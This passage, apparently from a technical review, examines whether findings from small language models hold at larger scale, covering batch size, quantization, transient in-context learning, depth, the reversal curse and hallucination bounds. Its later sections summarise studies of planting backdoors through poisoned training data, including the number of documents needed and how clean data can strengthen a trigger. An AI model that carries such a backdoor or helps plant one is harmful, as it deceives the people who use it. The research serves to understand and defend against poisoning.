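Since D = MK, the batch size that minimises the loss for a given D is proportional to D^(γ/(β+γ)). N does not appear because the formula assumes that model size affects only its own term. With constants fitted to 246 training runs, the formula reproduces Zhang and colleagues' pattern, but it can't be independent proof of that pattern because of this assumption. Schaipp checked the assumption by also fitting each model size separately. The joint formula predicted held-out runs slightly better in one dataset, while the separate fits did better in another, where the larger models had different optimizer settings. He also warns that the formula doesn't perfectly capture the effect of model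 size on the loss.

As of October 2026, *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) still describes the recent evidence as showing that the critical batch size depends little on model size. It adds that the critical batch size does depend on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The result about model size therefore applies to a given optimizer, and the direct comparisons only go up to 7 billion parameters.

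### Quantization and the data ratio

Quantization means storing a model's weights at lower precision. Developers usually train with 16 or 32 bits per weight, and many then round the trained weights to 4 bits, so each small group of weights can contain only 16 different values. The model takes up less memory and often runs faster, but its loss rises somewhat. Small models are convenient for testing how much rounding a model can tolerate.

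Kumar and colleagues argued in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) that rounding a finished model's weights does more damage as the number of training tokens grows relative to the number of parameters, plausibly because a model trained on more text has to store more in each weight. In a compute-optimal series this ratio stays the same, so the damage might look much the same at every size. A team that tested 4-bit rounding only on such models would underestimate the damage to a model trained for far longer. If the damage keeps growing, rounding finished models could become impractical as training sets expand. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Ouyang and colleagues (2024) also linked the damage to model size, the amount of data and the number of bits.

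In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) reply that these studies did not separate the effect of more data from that of the learning-rate schedule. Under a cosine schedule, the learning rate falls gradually over most of the run, so a longer run also takes more steps at low learning rates. Under a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the learning rate stays constant for most of the run and falls only in a final stretch, so researchers can lengthen the constant part and change the decay separately.

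SmolLM3, an open 3-billion-parameter model, used the second kind of schedule. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues rounded copies of it saved throughout training and measured the percentage increase in loss. The damage grew early on, changed little over roughly 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, and rose sharply when the learning rate fell. They then trained a 160-million-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at different points, the earliest at 12 billion tokens. The final damage was similar each time, although the data ratio ranged from about 75 to 625 tokens per parameter.

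Finally, they repeated Kumar and colleagues' analysis with models of 70 and 160 million parameters. Under the cosine schedule, the damage again increased with the amount of text. Under the other schedule, it increased more slowly in the smaller model and not at all in the larger one. They hypothesize that lowering the learning rate moves the model into a region where small changes to the weights raise the loss more. Measurements of the loss around the trained weights support this hypothesis.

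The SmolLM3 measurements show that a very large increase in training text doesn't necessarily increase the damage while the learning rate is constant. They can't show what would have happened if its developers had finished training earlier, since the run ends with a single decay. The experiment with 160 million parameters provides that evidence, though only for one small model and for ratios well below SmolLM3's. The results of varying the schedule and the amount of text separately are good evidence that the schedule accounts for much of the growth in damage that Kumar and colleagues reported.

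The reply doesn't rule out an effect of the data ratio. The damage still grew in the model with 70 million parameters, which has 2.3 times the data ratio of the larger model for the same amount of text. A weak effect that becomes visible only at high ratios could explain this, and two model sizes are too few to exclude it. Kumar and colleagues' observation still holds for models trained with a cosine schedule. But the reply undermines their explanation, and so any prediction based on it for models trained another way.

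Tests on briefly trained models can overstate robustness under either explanation. If the data ratio matters, these models have been trained on too little text to show the damage. A model saved before its learning rate falls will also look more robust than the finished one if the schedule matters.

The dispute is about rounding the weights of a finished model. Developers can also quantize during training, where both model size and the amount of training data seem to matter. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) finds that larger models can match full precision with fewer bits, and that the number of bits needed also depends on the amount of training text. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) keeps Kumar and colleagues' idea that quantization reduces a model's effective parameter count, and adds a separate account of how quantization disturbs training.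 Neither result settles what happens when a developer rounds the weights after training.

### Data ratios in released models

Open models now often have data ratios far above 20. The table uses sizes and token counts from Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues for models released up to 2025.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amber | 7 billion | 1.3 trillion | 190 |
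| OLMo 2, largest | 32 billion | 4–6 trillion | 125–190 |
| OLMo 2, smallest | 1 billion | 4–6 trillion | 4,000–6,000 |
| Apertus | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,700 |

The ratio tends to be lower for the larger models in a family, because developers often train all of them on similar amounts of text. The largest closed models may therefore be closer to 20 than SmolLM3 is, but their developers rarely publish the numbers.

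Training a model on many more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal changes what limits its performance. Schaipp quotes a version of the scaling law that Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated from Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the finite number of parameters adds 0.17 to the loss, and the finite amount of text adds another 0.17. With Apertus's 15 trillion tokens, the data term drops to 0.03 while the parameter term stays at 0.17. The exact values are uncertain because 15 trillion tokens is far beyond the range of the original runs, but most of the avoidable loss would then come from the model's limited size. If a small model trained on 20 tokens per parameter makes a mistake because it has seen too little text, a model of the same size trained like Apertus may not make it.

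Hyperparameters can also depend on the ratio. In AdamW, a widely used optimizer, weight decay makes the effect of old updates fade, so the final weights resemble an average over recent ones. Bergsma and colleagues measured the length of this average as a fraction of the whole training run:

τ = B/(ηλD)

where B is the batch size in tokens, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. The best value of τ fell roughly as (D/N)^(−0.5). In a compute-optimal series it would be the same for every model, and a team could easily take it for a constant. At Apertus's ratio, the trend gives only about a tenth of the value at 20, although Bergsma and colleagues tested ratios no higher than 1,280.

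A researcher can reproduce such a ratio with little compute. Training a 100-million-parameter model on 188 billion tokens matches Apertus's ratio and takes about 1.1 × 10^20 operations, slightly less than the largest run in the two-by-two example. Matching Apertus's 15 trillion tokens would take 80 times as much compute and raise the ratio to 150,000 tokens per parameter. A small model can match a larger one in training tokens or in tokens per parameter, but not both, so the researcher has to know which one the effect depends on. The evidence suggests that the critical batch size depends on the number of tokens and the best value of τ depends on the ratio.

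## Training duration and depth as separate kinds of scale

Longer training can replace the mechanism behind a result even when the model's size stays the same. In the best-documented case, researchers explained in-context learning by properties of the training data and confirmed the explanation in small models. The same kind of model then turned out to lose the ability if trained long enough.

### An ability that appears and then fades

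Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, asked what in the training data might lead language models to learn from examples in the prompt, which nobody designs them to do. Ordinary text is bursty, meaning that a rare name may be absent from thousands of documents and then occur ten times on one page. Word frequencies also roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the item of rank x has a probability proportional to 1/x^α. In natural languages α is about 1, so the hundredth most common word occurs about a hundredth as often as the most common one. A model has few chances to memorise a rare item, but an item that has just appeared will probably recur soon, so the context is useful.

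Chan and colleagues trained transformers with 12 layers and a width of 64 on images from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence contained eight drawings, each followed by its label, and then a ninth drawing whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training. In a bursty sequence, the ninth character had already appeared three times, so the model could either copy the label from the sequence (in-context learning) or recall it from earlier training (in-weights learning). To test for in-context learning, the researchers showed the model two unfamiliar characters, labelled 0 and 1 at random, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. To test for in-weights learning, they asked for the label of a familiar character that had not appeared earlier in the sequence.

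In-context learning became stronger and in-weights learning weaker as the share of bursty sequences rose, and as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600. When all characters were equally common, the models learned only in context, and when a few dominated, they mostly memorised those few. At a Zipf exponent of 1 they did both. Recurrent networks with the same depth and number of parameters never did better than chance on the in-context test. The explanation is therefore based on data statistics and requires the transformer architecture, but does not involve parameter count.

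These runs ended after 500,000 training steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained the same 12-layer model on bursty sequences only, and continued most runs to 50 million steps. Accuracy on the in-context test kept rising past 500,000 steps, peaked, and then declined until the ability was gone. Meanwhile, in-weights learning slowly improved and the training loss kept falling, so the decline didn't show in the loss. Chan and colleagues had already noticed some drift towards in-weights learning when part of the data was not bursty. That drift was less surprising than the decline in the longer runs, because copying from the context can't solve non-bursty sequences, but it could solve every sequence in the longer runs.

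The data were just as bursty at the end of training as at the beginning. The explanation failed at premise 4, applied to training duration instead of parameter count, because another mechanism grew until it displaced the first.

Training for longer in this experiment also meant repeating the same drawings more often, because the training set had only 32,000 of them. With 12,800 characters, which the researchers made by rotating and flipping the originals, in-context learning faded more slowly, perhaps because each character came up less often. A Zipf exponent of 1 delayed the peak, and an exponent of 2 prevented in-context learning altogether. Training steps in these experiments therefore can't be converted into a number of tokens at which a language model should lose in-context learning.

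### Why the ability fades

Singh and colleagues suspected that in-context and in-weights learning compete for space in the vectors that carry information between layers. Wider models have more of this space, and their in-context learning peaked higher and declined more gradually. When the researchers trained models on data that allowed only one solution, extra width consistently helped in-weights learning but not in-context learning. So when both solutions were possible, width probably helped in-context learning by reducing competition. Penalising large weights also stopped in-context learning from fading for as long as the runs lasted. The penalty worked when applied to the image encoder or to the networks that process each position separately, where earlier research had located memorised information, but not when applied only to the attention layers.

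This evidence is indirect, and a follow-up looked inside the model. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the fading in a two-layer, attention-only transformer. They found that the final strategy was a hybrid, which they called context-constrained in-weights learning. The model had memorised which label belongs to which character, but it could produce the label only if that label also appeared in the sequence. In-context learning and the hybrid coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences. The model had been asked to identify each of the 12,800 characters about 230 times by the start of this period and about 1,600 times by the end.

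The switch happened almost entirely in the first layer. At first its heads passed information from each drawing to the label that followed it, and the second layer used this to find the label of the matching drawing. Later the first-layer heads made each position attend to itself, and the second layer picked out the label that training had associated with the character. When the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into copies of the model from earlier in training, the copies behaved almost as before, so the two strategies share the second layer and compete for the first.

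Sharing explains why in-context learning appears at all. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new model made little progress for a long time. Given the second layer of a model that had already finished on the hybrid strategy, it learned quickly. The researchers summarised both relationships in a small model with the loss

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

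Gradient descent adjusts the vectors a, b, c and d, and asterisks mark their target values. The symbol ⊗ denotes every product of one entry from each vector, so a strategy works only when all its parts are right. The first bracket is the error of in-context learning, and the factor after it is the error of the hybrid. Both use b and c, which represent the second layer, while a and d represent competing uses of the first. The last term penalises having both a and d. The constant μ is a small error that in-context learning cannot remove, so the loss is lowest when d is at its target and a is zero. But a is faster to learn because it has only 20 entries, while d has 160. In simulations, a almost reached its target and then fell back to zero as d formed.

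If μ is zero, the faster strategy wins permanently. The researchers reasoned that μ might come from the difficulty of matching two different drawings of the same character, so they used the same drawing in both the context and the question. In-context learning then persisted in both the two-layer model and the earlier study's 12-layer models. Text repeats words exactly, which may be one reason to expect in-context learning to fade more slowly, or not at all, in language models.

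*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes another account of why in-context learning comes first, in which it is initially more accurate than in-weights learning for rare classes. The paper also lists other structures that form and then vanish, including some in language modelling and in modular arithmetic.

### Fading in language models

The 2023 experiments did not include large language models. Singh and colleagues suggested that the many rare words in natural text might explain why nobody had reported fading in those models. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) found fading in one narrow ability. They studied copies of the MultiBERTs saved during training, in which the models learn to fill in missing words in Wikipedia articles and books. In sentences of the form "The dog is happy", they replaced the noun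 and the adjective with random vectors that the model had never seen, then tested whether a simple classifier could tell from the model's internal activations which was which. The classifier succeeded on copies from early in training but did no better than chance on those from the end. For real words, the benefit of context declined much more slowly. Anand and colleagues report the same loss for unseen tokens in Pythia-1.4B, a model that predicts the next token.

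The evidence from larger models looks different. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) followed the open models OLMo 3 and Apertus through pretraining on 9 to 90 times the compute-optimal amount of text. Accuracy stayed stable throughout when the prompt contained correctly labelled examples. The researchers also tested prompts in which following an easier pattern would give the wrong answer. In one test, the prompt contained subtractions and additions whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem whose answer broke the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo model got 81 per cent right after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion.

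A single further training step changed the answers very little, so the swings are not ordinary step-to-step noise. Averaging the weights of five saved copies reduced the swings but did not eliminate them. Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training may determine which prevails. Further training on selected text did push the model steadily towards one or the other, though they tried this on only one test. The larger model generalised more often than the 7-billion-parameter one, which followed the shallow pattern almost throughout on some tests.

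Ordinary in-context learning has therefore not faded in these models after trillions of tokens. However, whether a model follows its examples when something easier is available does change during training, and that change can reverse. Researchers who tested the 32-billion-parameter model only at 2.19 trillion tokens would have concluded that it lacked an ability it had shortly before and shortly afterwards.

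### Phases that occur in the same order

Other aspects of training follow a similar course in models of very different sizes. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared 1,418 saved copies of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Most were transformers, but the team also trained small models of two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. They recorded the probability that each copy gave to tens of thousands of words in sentences absent from the training data. They then compared each probability with the word's frequency, its similarity in meaning to the preceding words, and its n-gram probability, which is how often the word follows the previous n − 1 words in the training text.

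The correlation with word frequency peaked first, then the correlation with two-word sequences, and so on up to five-word sequences. Because these quantities overlap, the researchers also fitted a regression that predicted the model's log-probabilities from frequency, five-word sequences and similarity. The weight on frequency first rose sharply, then fell while the weight on five-word sequences rose, and finally both settled. At its best, the regression explained 86 to 98 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. After the first few dozen steps (the first 128 for the smallest model), the regression always explained at least half.

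Models of different sizes go through the same phases in the same order and with the same general shape, but the timing differs. In the Pythia family, larger models usually enter each phase earlier, whereas of the two GPT-2 sizes, the smaller enters earlier. Measuring training in tokens instead of steps doesn't align the phases any better. The strength of the phases also varies with size, as small models keep more of their reliance on word frequency and gain less from longer sequences. Two models that have seen the same number of tokens can therefore be in different phases, and a difference between them may reflect how far each has progressed.

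These phases don't contradict the fading or the sudden swings. The regression describes predictions averaged over many ordinary words, and it leaves up to half of the variation unexplained. The average can settle while the model changes its answer on the few inputs where two strategies disagree. Michaelov and colleagues provide good evidence that the broad course of learning follows the same order across nearly three orders of magnitude in parameter count. But that order gives little assurance about how long the mechanism behind a particular ability will last.

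### Why induction takes two layers

Depth can impose a different kind of limit, because some mechanisms need one layer to prepare information for a later one. An induction head, for example, predicts that the current token will be followed by whatever followed it earlier in the text. In an attention-only transformer, the standard circuit for this needs at least two layers.

An attention head at position i gives each earlier position j a score, and the scores determine how much information it takes from each position. In the first layer, a position's vector contains only its own token x and its place in the sequence. The score is therefore

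s(i, j) = q(x_i, i) · k(x_j, j)

where q and k are functions that the head has learned, each producing a vector. The token before position j does not enter the formula. Now compare two sequences:

A B C D A

C B A D A

The next token should be B in the first sequence and D in the second. But B is second and D is fourth in both sequences, so the final A gives B the same attention score in each, and likewise D. The head therefore can't favour B in one sequence and D in the other. It can find the earlier A, since that token matches the current one, but the vector there contains nothing about what came next, so copying from it yields A. Adding more heads to the same layer or making them wider doesn't remove this limitation.

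A second layer removes the obstacle. A first-layer head attends to the previous position and copies its token forward, so the vector at B also records that A came before it. A second-layer head at the final A can then find B by searching for a position preceded by A, and copy it. The function k is now k(x_j, x_(j−1), j), which includes the missing token.

A single layer can learn a fixed association of the form "if this label appeared earlier and the current character is that one, predict the label". Singh and colleagues confirmed in 2025 that a one-layer model learns the hybrid strategy this way. A researcher who studied only one-layer models might conclude that transformers trained on bursty data rely on memorised associations. A two-layer model trained for long enough would seem to confirm this, even though it had enough layers for in-context learning and had used them that way earlier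 in training.

Above the minimum depth, adding layers may make little difference. In their 2023 experiments, Singh and colleagues found that width affected the fading but depth had no consistent effect, and a model with 18 layers reached a lower peak than one with 12. Width and depth both add parameters, so "model size" alone doesn't describe the result.

### Depth against width at a fixed parameter count

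Because a model's parameter count N is roughly proportional to depth × width², a model with four times the layers has about the same parameter count if it is half as wide. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 152 combinations of depth and width at twelve parameter counts from 0.3 to 50 million, training each model on web text one byte at a time. The best depth grew roughly as N^0.46, which implies that the best width grows as N^0.27. With ten times the parameters, the best model would be about 2.9 times as deep and 1.9 times as wide. These exponents come from one training recipe, in which the amount of text also grew with N. The number of attention heads changed along with the width, so the comparison does not isolate the effects of depth and width.

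Their proposed explanation also holds only above a certain model size. They measured how strongly a model's output responds to small changes in its input, and expected shapes with a weaker response to have a lower loss. Among models of the same size but different shapes, the correlation between response and loss was at least 0.95 from 10 million parameters upwards, but slightly negative at 1 million and 1.6 million. A team that worked only with the smallest models would have rejected an explanation that fits the larger ones well.

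Sun and colleagues measured only the loss, which is a poor measure of performance on compositional tasks, where the result of one step is the input to the next. Suppose one token in a thousand involves such a task, and a deeper model raises the probability of the right answer there from 0.1 to 0.9. The average loss falls by only about 0.002 (ln 9 ÷ 1,000), and slightly worse predictions on ordinary words would hide the gain. The induction circuit is a composition of two steps, which is a reason to expect that some compositional tasks require a minimum depth. Finding those minimum depths requires testing the tasks directly, at several depths and a fixed parameter count.

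### What to report for each axis

A study that calls a mechanism independent of parameter count should report each model's depth and width as well as its parameter count. It can't vary depth alone, because adding layers at a fixed width adds parameters, and adding them at a fixed parameter count makes the model narrower. Runs of both kinds help separate the effects of depth, width and parameter count. The study should also report the smallest depth at which the mechanism forms and whether an argument like the one for induction explains that minimum. Without such an argument, the mechanism might be missing from the shallowest models tested because of too little width or training rather than too few layers.

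For duration, the study should report when the effect appears, how it changes across several saved copies of the model, and when it was last measured. The runs can only show that the effect persists until that last measurement, and if it is still rising or falling then, there is no stable value to apply to larger models. Researchers should also report how often the training data repeat, since training can be long because it reuses a small dataset, as with 50 million steps on 32,000 drawings, or because the dataset is large, as with a single pass over trillions of tokens. If models of different sizes enter the same phase at different times, researchers should compare them at equal phases as well as at equal token counts.

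The data ratio has to appear alongside these figures. If an effect is weaker in a larger model trained on the same text, the cause may be the model's size or that it is less far along in training for its size. Training the larger model for longer can distinguish the two. If the effect returns to its former strength, it was weaker only because the larger model was at an earlier stage of training.

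## Explanations that rest on statistics of the training data

Premise 2 is unusually easy to check for explanations that rest on data statistics, since anyone with the training text can do the counting. But some process has to turn those statistics into behaviour, and that process can depend on the model.

These explanations take four forms. The text may lack something a model would need to learn, or it may set a minimum error rate for any model trained on it. A behaviour may appear once a model has trained on a certain number of examples. The statistics of the text may also determine how fast the loss falls as the amount of text grows.

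### Information missing from the text

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can also say who the first woman in space was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models often can't do this. A model that has learned a fact from sentences that put the name before the description doesn't recall the name when given the description.

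Their main experiment used invented people, who couldn't have appeared in the pretraining data. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 paraphrases. They added another 30 facts in both orders so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed. On facts with the description first, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7 per cent of the time when prompted with the description, but the right description 0.1 per cent of the time when prompted with the name. On facts with the name first, it scored 50 per cent in the order of training and zero in reverse.

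A model with zero accuracy could still have learned something, so the researchers also compared the probability it gave the correct name with the probability it gave a random name from the same data. They did this for three training runs each of models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. None of the twelve comparisons showed a significant difference, and in eleven of them the correct name was on average slightly less probable than the random one. The results thus show no sign of an ability beginning to form over a 500-fold range of parameter count. Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters failed in the same way on reversed instructions.

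The proposed explanation is the order in which the text gives the name and the description. A sentence with the name first trains the model to predict the description from the name, but not the name from the description. Berglund and colleagues tentatively suggest that the resulting weight change stores information about the description with the name, but not information about the name with the description. The explanation does not include parameter count because a model of any size has to make the same predictions when it trains on the sentence.

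The information is missing only in a narrow sense, since the sentence logically implies its reverse, and models can make the inference when the sentence is in the prompt. The text lacks the fact in the required order, which matters only because of how the models train. Changing the training objective changes the result. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 per cent accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model family that learns by filling in blanks, against zero for Llama. A different fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping chosen pieces such as names intact. With the same compute, these models did far better on reversal tasks than standard ones.

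The result therefore carries over between model sizes that share an objective, which is a condition under premise 3. It doesn't seem to be specific to fine-tuning, since Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models they trained from scratch on synthetic text. Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training examples influence a model's outputs and found that examples in the matching order had far more influence than reversed ones.

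More text can remove individual failures without changing the mechanism. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a parent for 79 per cent of 1,000 celebrities, but when given those parents' names, it identified the child only 33 per cent of the time. It presumably succeeded in those cases because the training text states some of these relationships in both orders. Berglund and colleagues couldn't inspect that text and treat the result as tentative. Golovneva and colleagues argue that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens because, under Zipf's law, many facts are so rare that they may never appear in the other order.

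A large model could also work around this limit while answering. When asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, it might list famous actors, recall each one's mother and stop at Tom Cruise. Each recall goes from actor to mother, the direction the model learned, and once the fact is in the context, the model can reverse it. If larger models do this more often, premise 4 fails for their answers, even though their weights still store the fact in only one direction.

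### A minimum error rate for calibrated models

The training text can also leave a model with no basis for choosing between a true statement and a false one. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that this sets a minimum rate of hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods. The result concerns base models, which have only been pretrained, and arbitrary facts that a learner can't work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday.

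It also requires the model to be calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she predicts a 30 per cent chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability appear in natural text with that frequency, on average.

If a fifth of the training documents each state a fact that occurs in no other document, then about a fifth of further documents from the same source will state facts that are new to the model. This is the Good–Turing estimate. A calibrated model therefore has to give unseen statements a total probability of about one fifth. But it can't distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

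For the exact statement, let n be the number of training documents, each with at most one fact. Let m be the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. If h is the share of the model's output that consists of false statements, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

h ≥ m − ε − 3r/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here ε measures miscalibration and is zero for a perfectly calibrated model, and r is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to possible false ones. The theorem assumes that the documents are independent samples and contain no errors. It also assumes regularity, which means that, given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency.

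Take a million documents, 200,000 of which state a fact found nowhere else, so that m is 0.2. If falsehoods outnumber facts by a million to one and the model is perfectly calibrated, setting δ to 0.01 gives

h ≥ 0.2 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.0062 ≈ 0.193

With 99 per cent probability, at least 19 per cent of the statements the model generates are false. A miscalibration of 0.05 would lower this minimum to 14 per cent. The 20 per cent is a share of documents, not of distinct facts. If the other 800,000 documents repeated 8,000 famous facts a hundred times each, 96 per cent of distinct facts would appear only once, but they would still account for only 20 per cent of the documents.

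The theorem's minimum error rate does not depend on parameter count because the theorem holds for any learning algorithm. However, a small model may exceed that minimum for reasons that do depend on size. Kalai and Vempala mention limited capacity as one possible cause of invented references to articles. Real references usually appear in the training text many times, so there is no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong. The minimum therefore applies to a larger model trained on the same text, but the rate measured in the small model may not. To separate these effects, a researcher can compare the small model's errors on facts seen once with its errors on facts seen often.

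The share of facts that appear once may change as the collection of text grows, although it often stays constant in data that follow Zipf's law. The strength of the bound can also depend on n. If regularity covers only the chance of being true, not the expected frequency, the third term is n times as large, or 300 in the example. *Innovation* (2026) notes that this weaker bound becomes vacuous for a large enough collection. Regularity is also hard to verify with small models. Someone who sees them fail to predict people's lunches may conclude that lunches are arbitrary, even if the text contains a pattern that a larger model would find.

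Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They give the example of birthdays: if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of them wrong. The 2023 formula says nothing useful here, because each person has only 364 wrong dates for one right one, which makes the term 3r/δ about 0.82. In the new theorem, m is the share of training examples whose question receives an answer exactly once. With at least 99 per cent probability, the error rate is at least

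m − 2/k − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − ε

where k is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and ε is a simpler measure of miscalibration. For 100 million examples, with m at 0.2 and k at 364, a calibrated model's error rate is at least 0.18. They also prove that an efficient algorithm can produce a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about m, so no general argument could raise the minimum much further.

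Pretraining tends to produce calibration. If the high probabilities a model gives to statements are too high on average, scaling them down lowers the loss. Training should produce this adjustment in any model flexible enough to represent it.

Later training may not preserve a model's calibration, and if it doesn't, the minimum hallucination rate no longer applies. In figures OpenAI published in 2023, the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and reinforcement learning made it less so. Kalai and colleagues state that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated.

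Kalai and colleagues attribute the hallucinations that remain in finished models largely to how developers test them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so a model does better by guessing. If they are right, the finding holds in finished models partly because of a different mechanism, which is the replacement that premise 4 rules out. Models would then keep guessing even if developers removed the facts that appear only once in the training text.

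### A number of exposures

The third kind of explanation concerns how many examples a model has to see before it learns something. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied this question for backdoors planted in pretraining data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, so that affecting a larger model would take far more documents.

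The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained three models in each of the 24 resulting settings, for a total of 72. They measured success by the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor.

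With 250 or 500 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size and perplexity rose by more than 200, but with 100 documents it didn't work at any size. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the 600-million-parameter model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. Success followed the number of documents rather than their share of the text.

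In this account, a model needs a certain number of weight updates on the relevant examples, and the rest of the text hardly interferes because it doesn't contain the trigger. The explanation doesn't depend on parameter count or the total amount of text. But both grew together in the main series, so two effects of scale might cancel. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues point out, while more clean text might dilute the poisoned documents. In the runs with half and double the text, this fourfold range of clean text made little difference at a fixed model size, which suggests that there is not much dilution for size to offset. This is only a partial check, because the amount of text varied more than twentyfold across the main series.

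The numbers of inserted documents tested are also widely spaced. If one size of model needed 110 documents and another needed 240, both would fail at 100 and succeed at 250. The results could therefore miss a difference of almost 2.5 times in the required number, which limits what they imply for much larger models.

Souly and colleagues separated the number of poisoned examples from their share more directly in experiments that kept model size fixed, so a change in size cannot have cancelled an effect of dilution. They continued the training of Pythia-6.9B with examples that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poisoned shares from 0.1 to 5 per cent, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples seen. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

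They also found that the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch. The researchers suspect that the effect depends on the number of successive updates that include poisoned examples rather than the total number of examples. In a long pretraining run with a few hundred scattered poisoned documents, most batches contain none and few contain more than one, so the two counts are nearly equal.

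The backdoor also faded slowly when training continued on clean text, at a rate that depended on how the examples had been mixed in. Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about what controls the rate, because they compared only three mixtures. Fading could make the number of documents needed depend on model size. If 250 documents are spread evenly through training, they are about 48 million tokens apart for the 600-million-parameter model and about a billion apart for the largest. If backdoors faded at the same rate per token in models of all sizes, the largest should need more documents. The similar results across sizes suggest that fading was too slow to matter over these intervals, or that it is slower in larger models. The backdoors did not persist through the later fine-tuning that the researchers tried, so the result applies to base models.

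### When clean examples strengthen the effect

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data makes a model learn a behaviour that the poisoned examples alone don't teach. Clean data can therefore do more than dilute the poisoned examples, contrary to what a constant count of poisoned examples suggests.

In one experiment, researchers instructed a model to speak German and had it write lists of numbers, which contained no German, for a user called Michael. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 of these exchanges, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added to the training data 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. The new model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never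 otherwise. Training on the 5,000 exchanges alone for as many steps still had no effect, so the larger number of training steps doesn't explain the change.

A small network that classifies handwritten digits showed a similar pattern. With the poisoned images alone, a mark in the corner caused it to misclassify 9.8 per cent of test images of digits that had never been poisoned. Adding clean images of the poisoned digits raised this to 60.5 per cent. Adding the same number of clean images of other digits instead lowered it to 6.2 per cent, so the kind of clean data matters as well as the amount.

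The proposed reason is that every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the unusual behaviour. Clean examples show the task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the better predictor. Clarke and colleagues express this with a regression that penalises large coefficients. The share of the behaviour that the model learns is

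S = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qk))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, k the number of clean ones, and q a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how strongly the penalty discourages linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give a share of 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean ones.

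As the number of clean examples increases, S approaches 1/(1 + c/p), which depends on the number of poisoned examples but not on their share. This may be linked to the pretraining result. Ordinary text includes an enormous amount without the trigger, so a model in pretraining may already be close to this limit, where more clean text no longer changes S.

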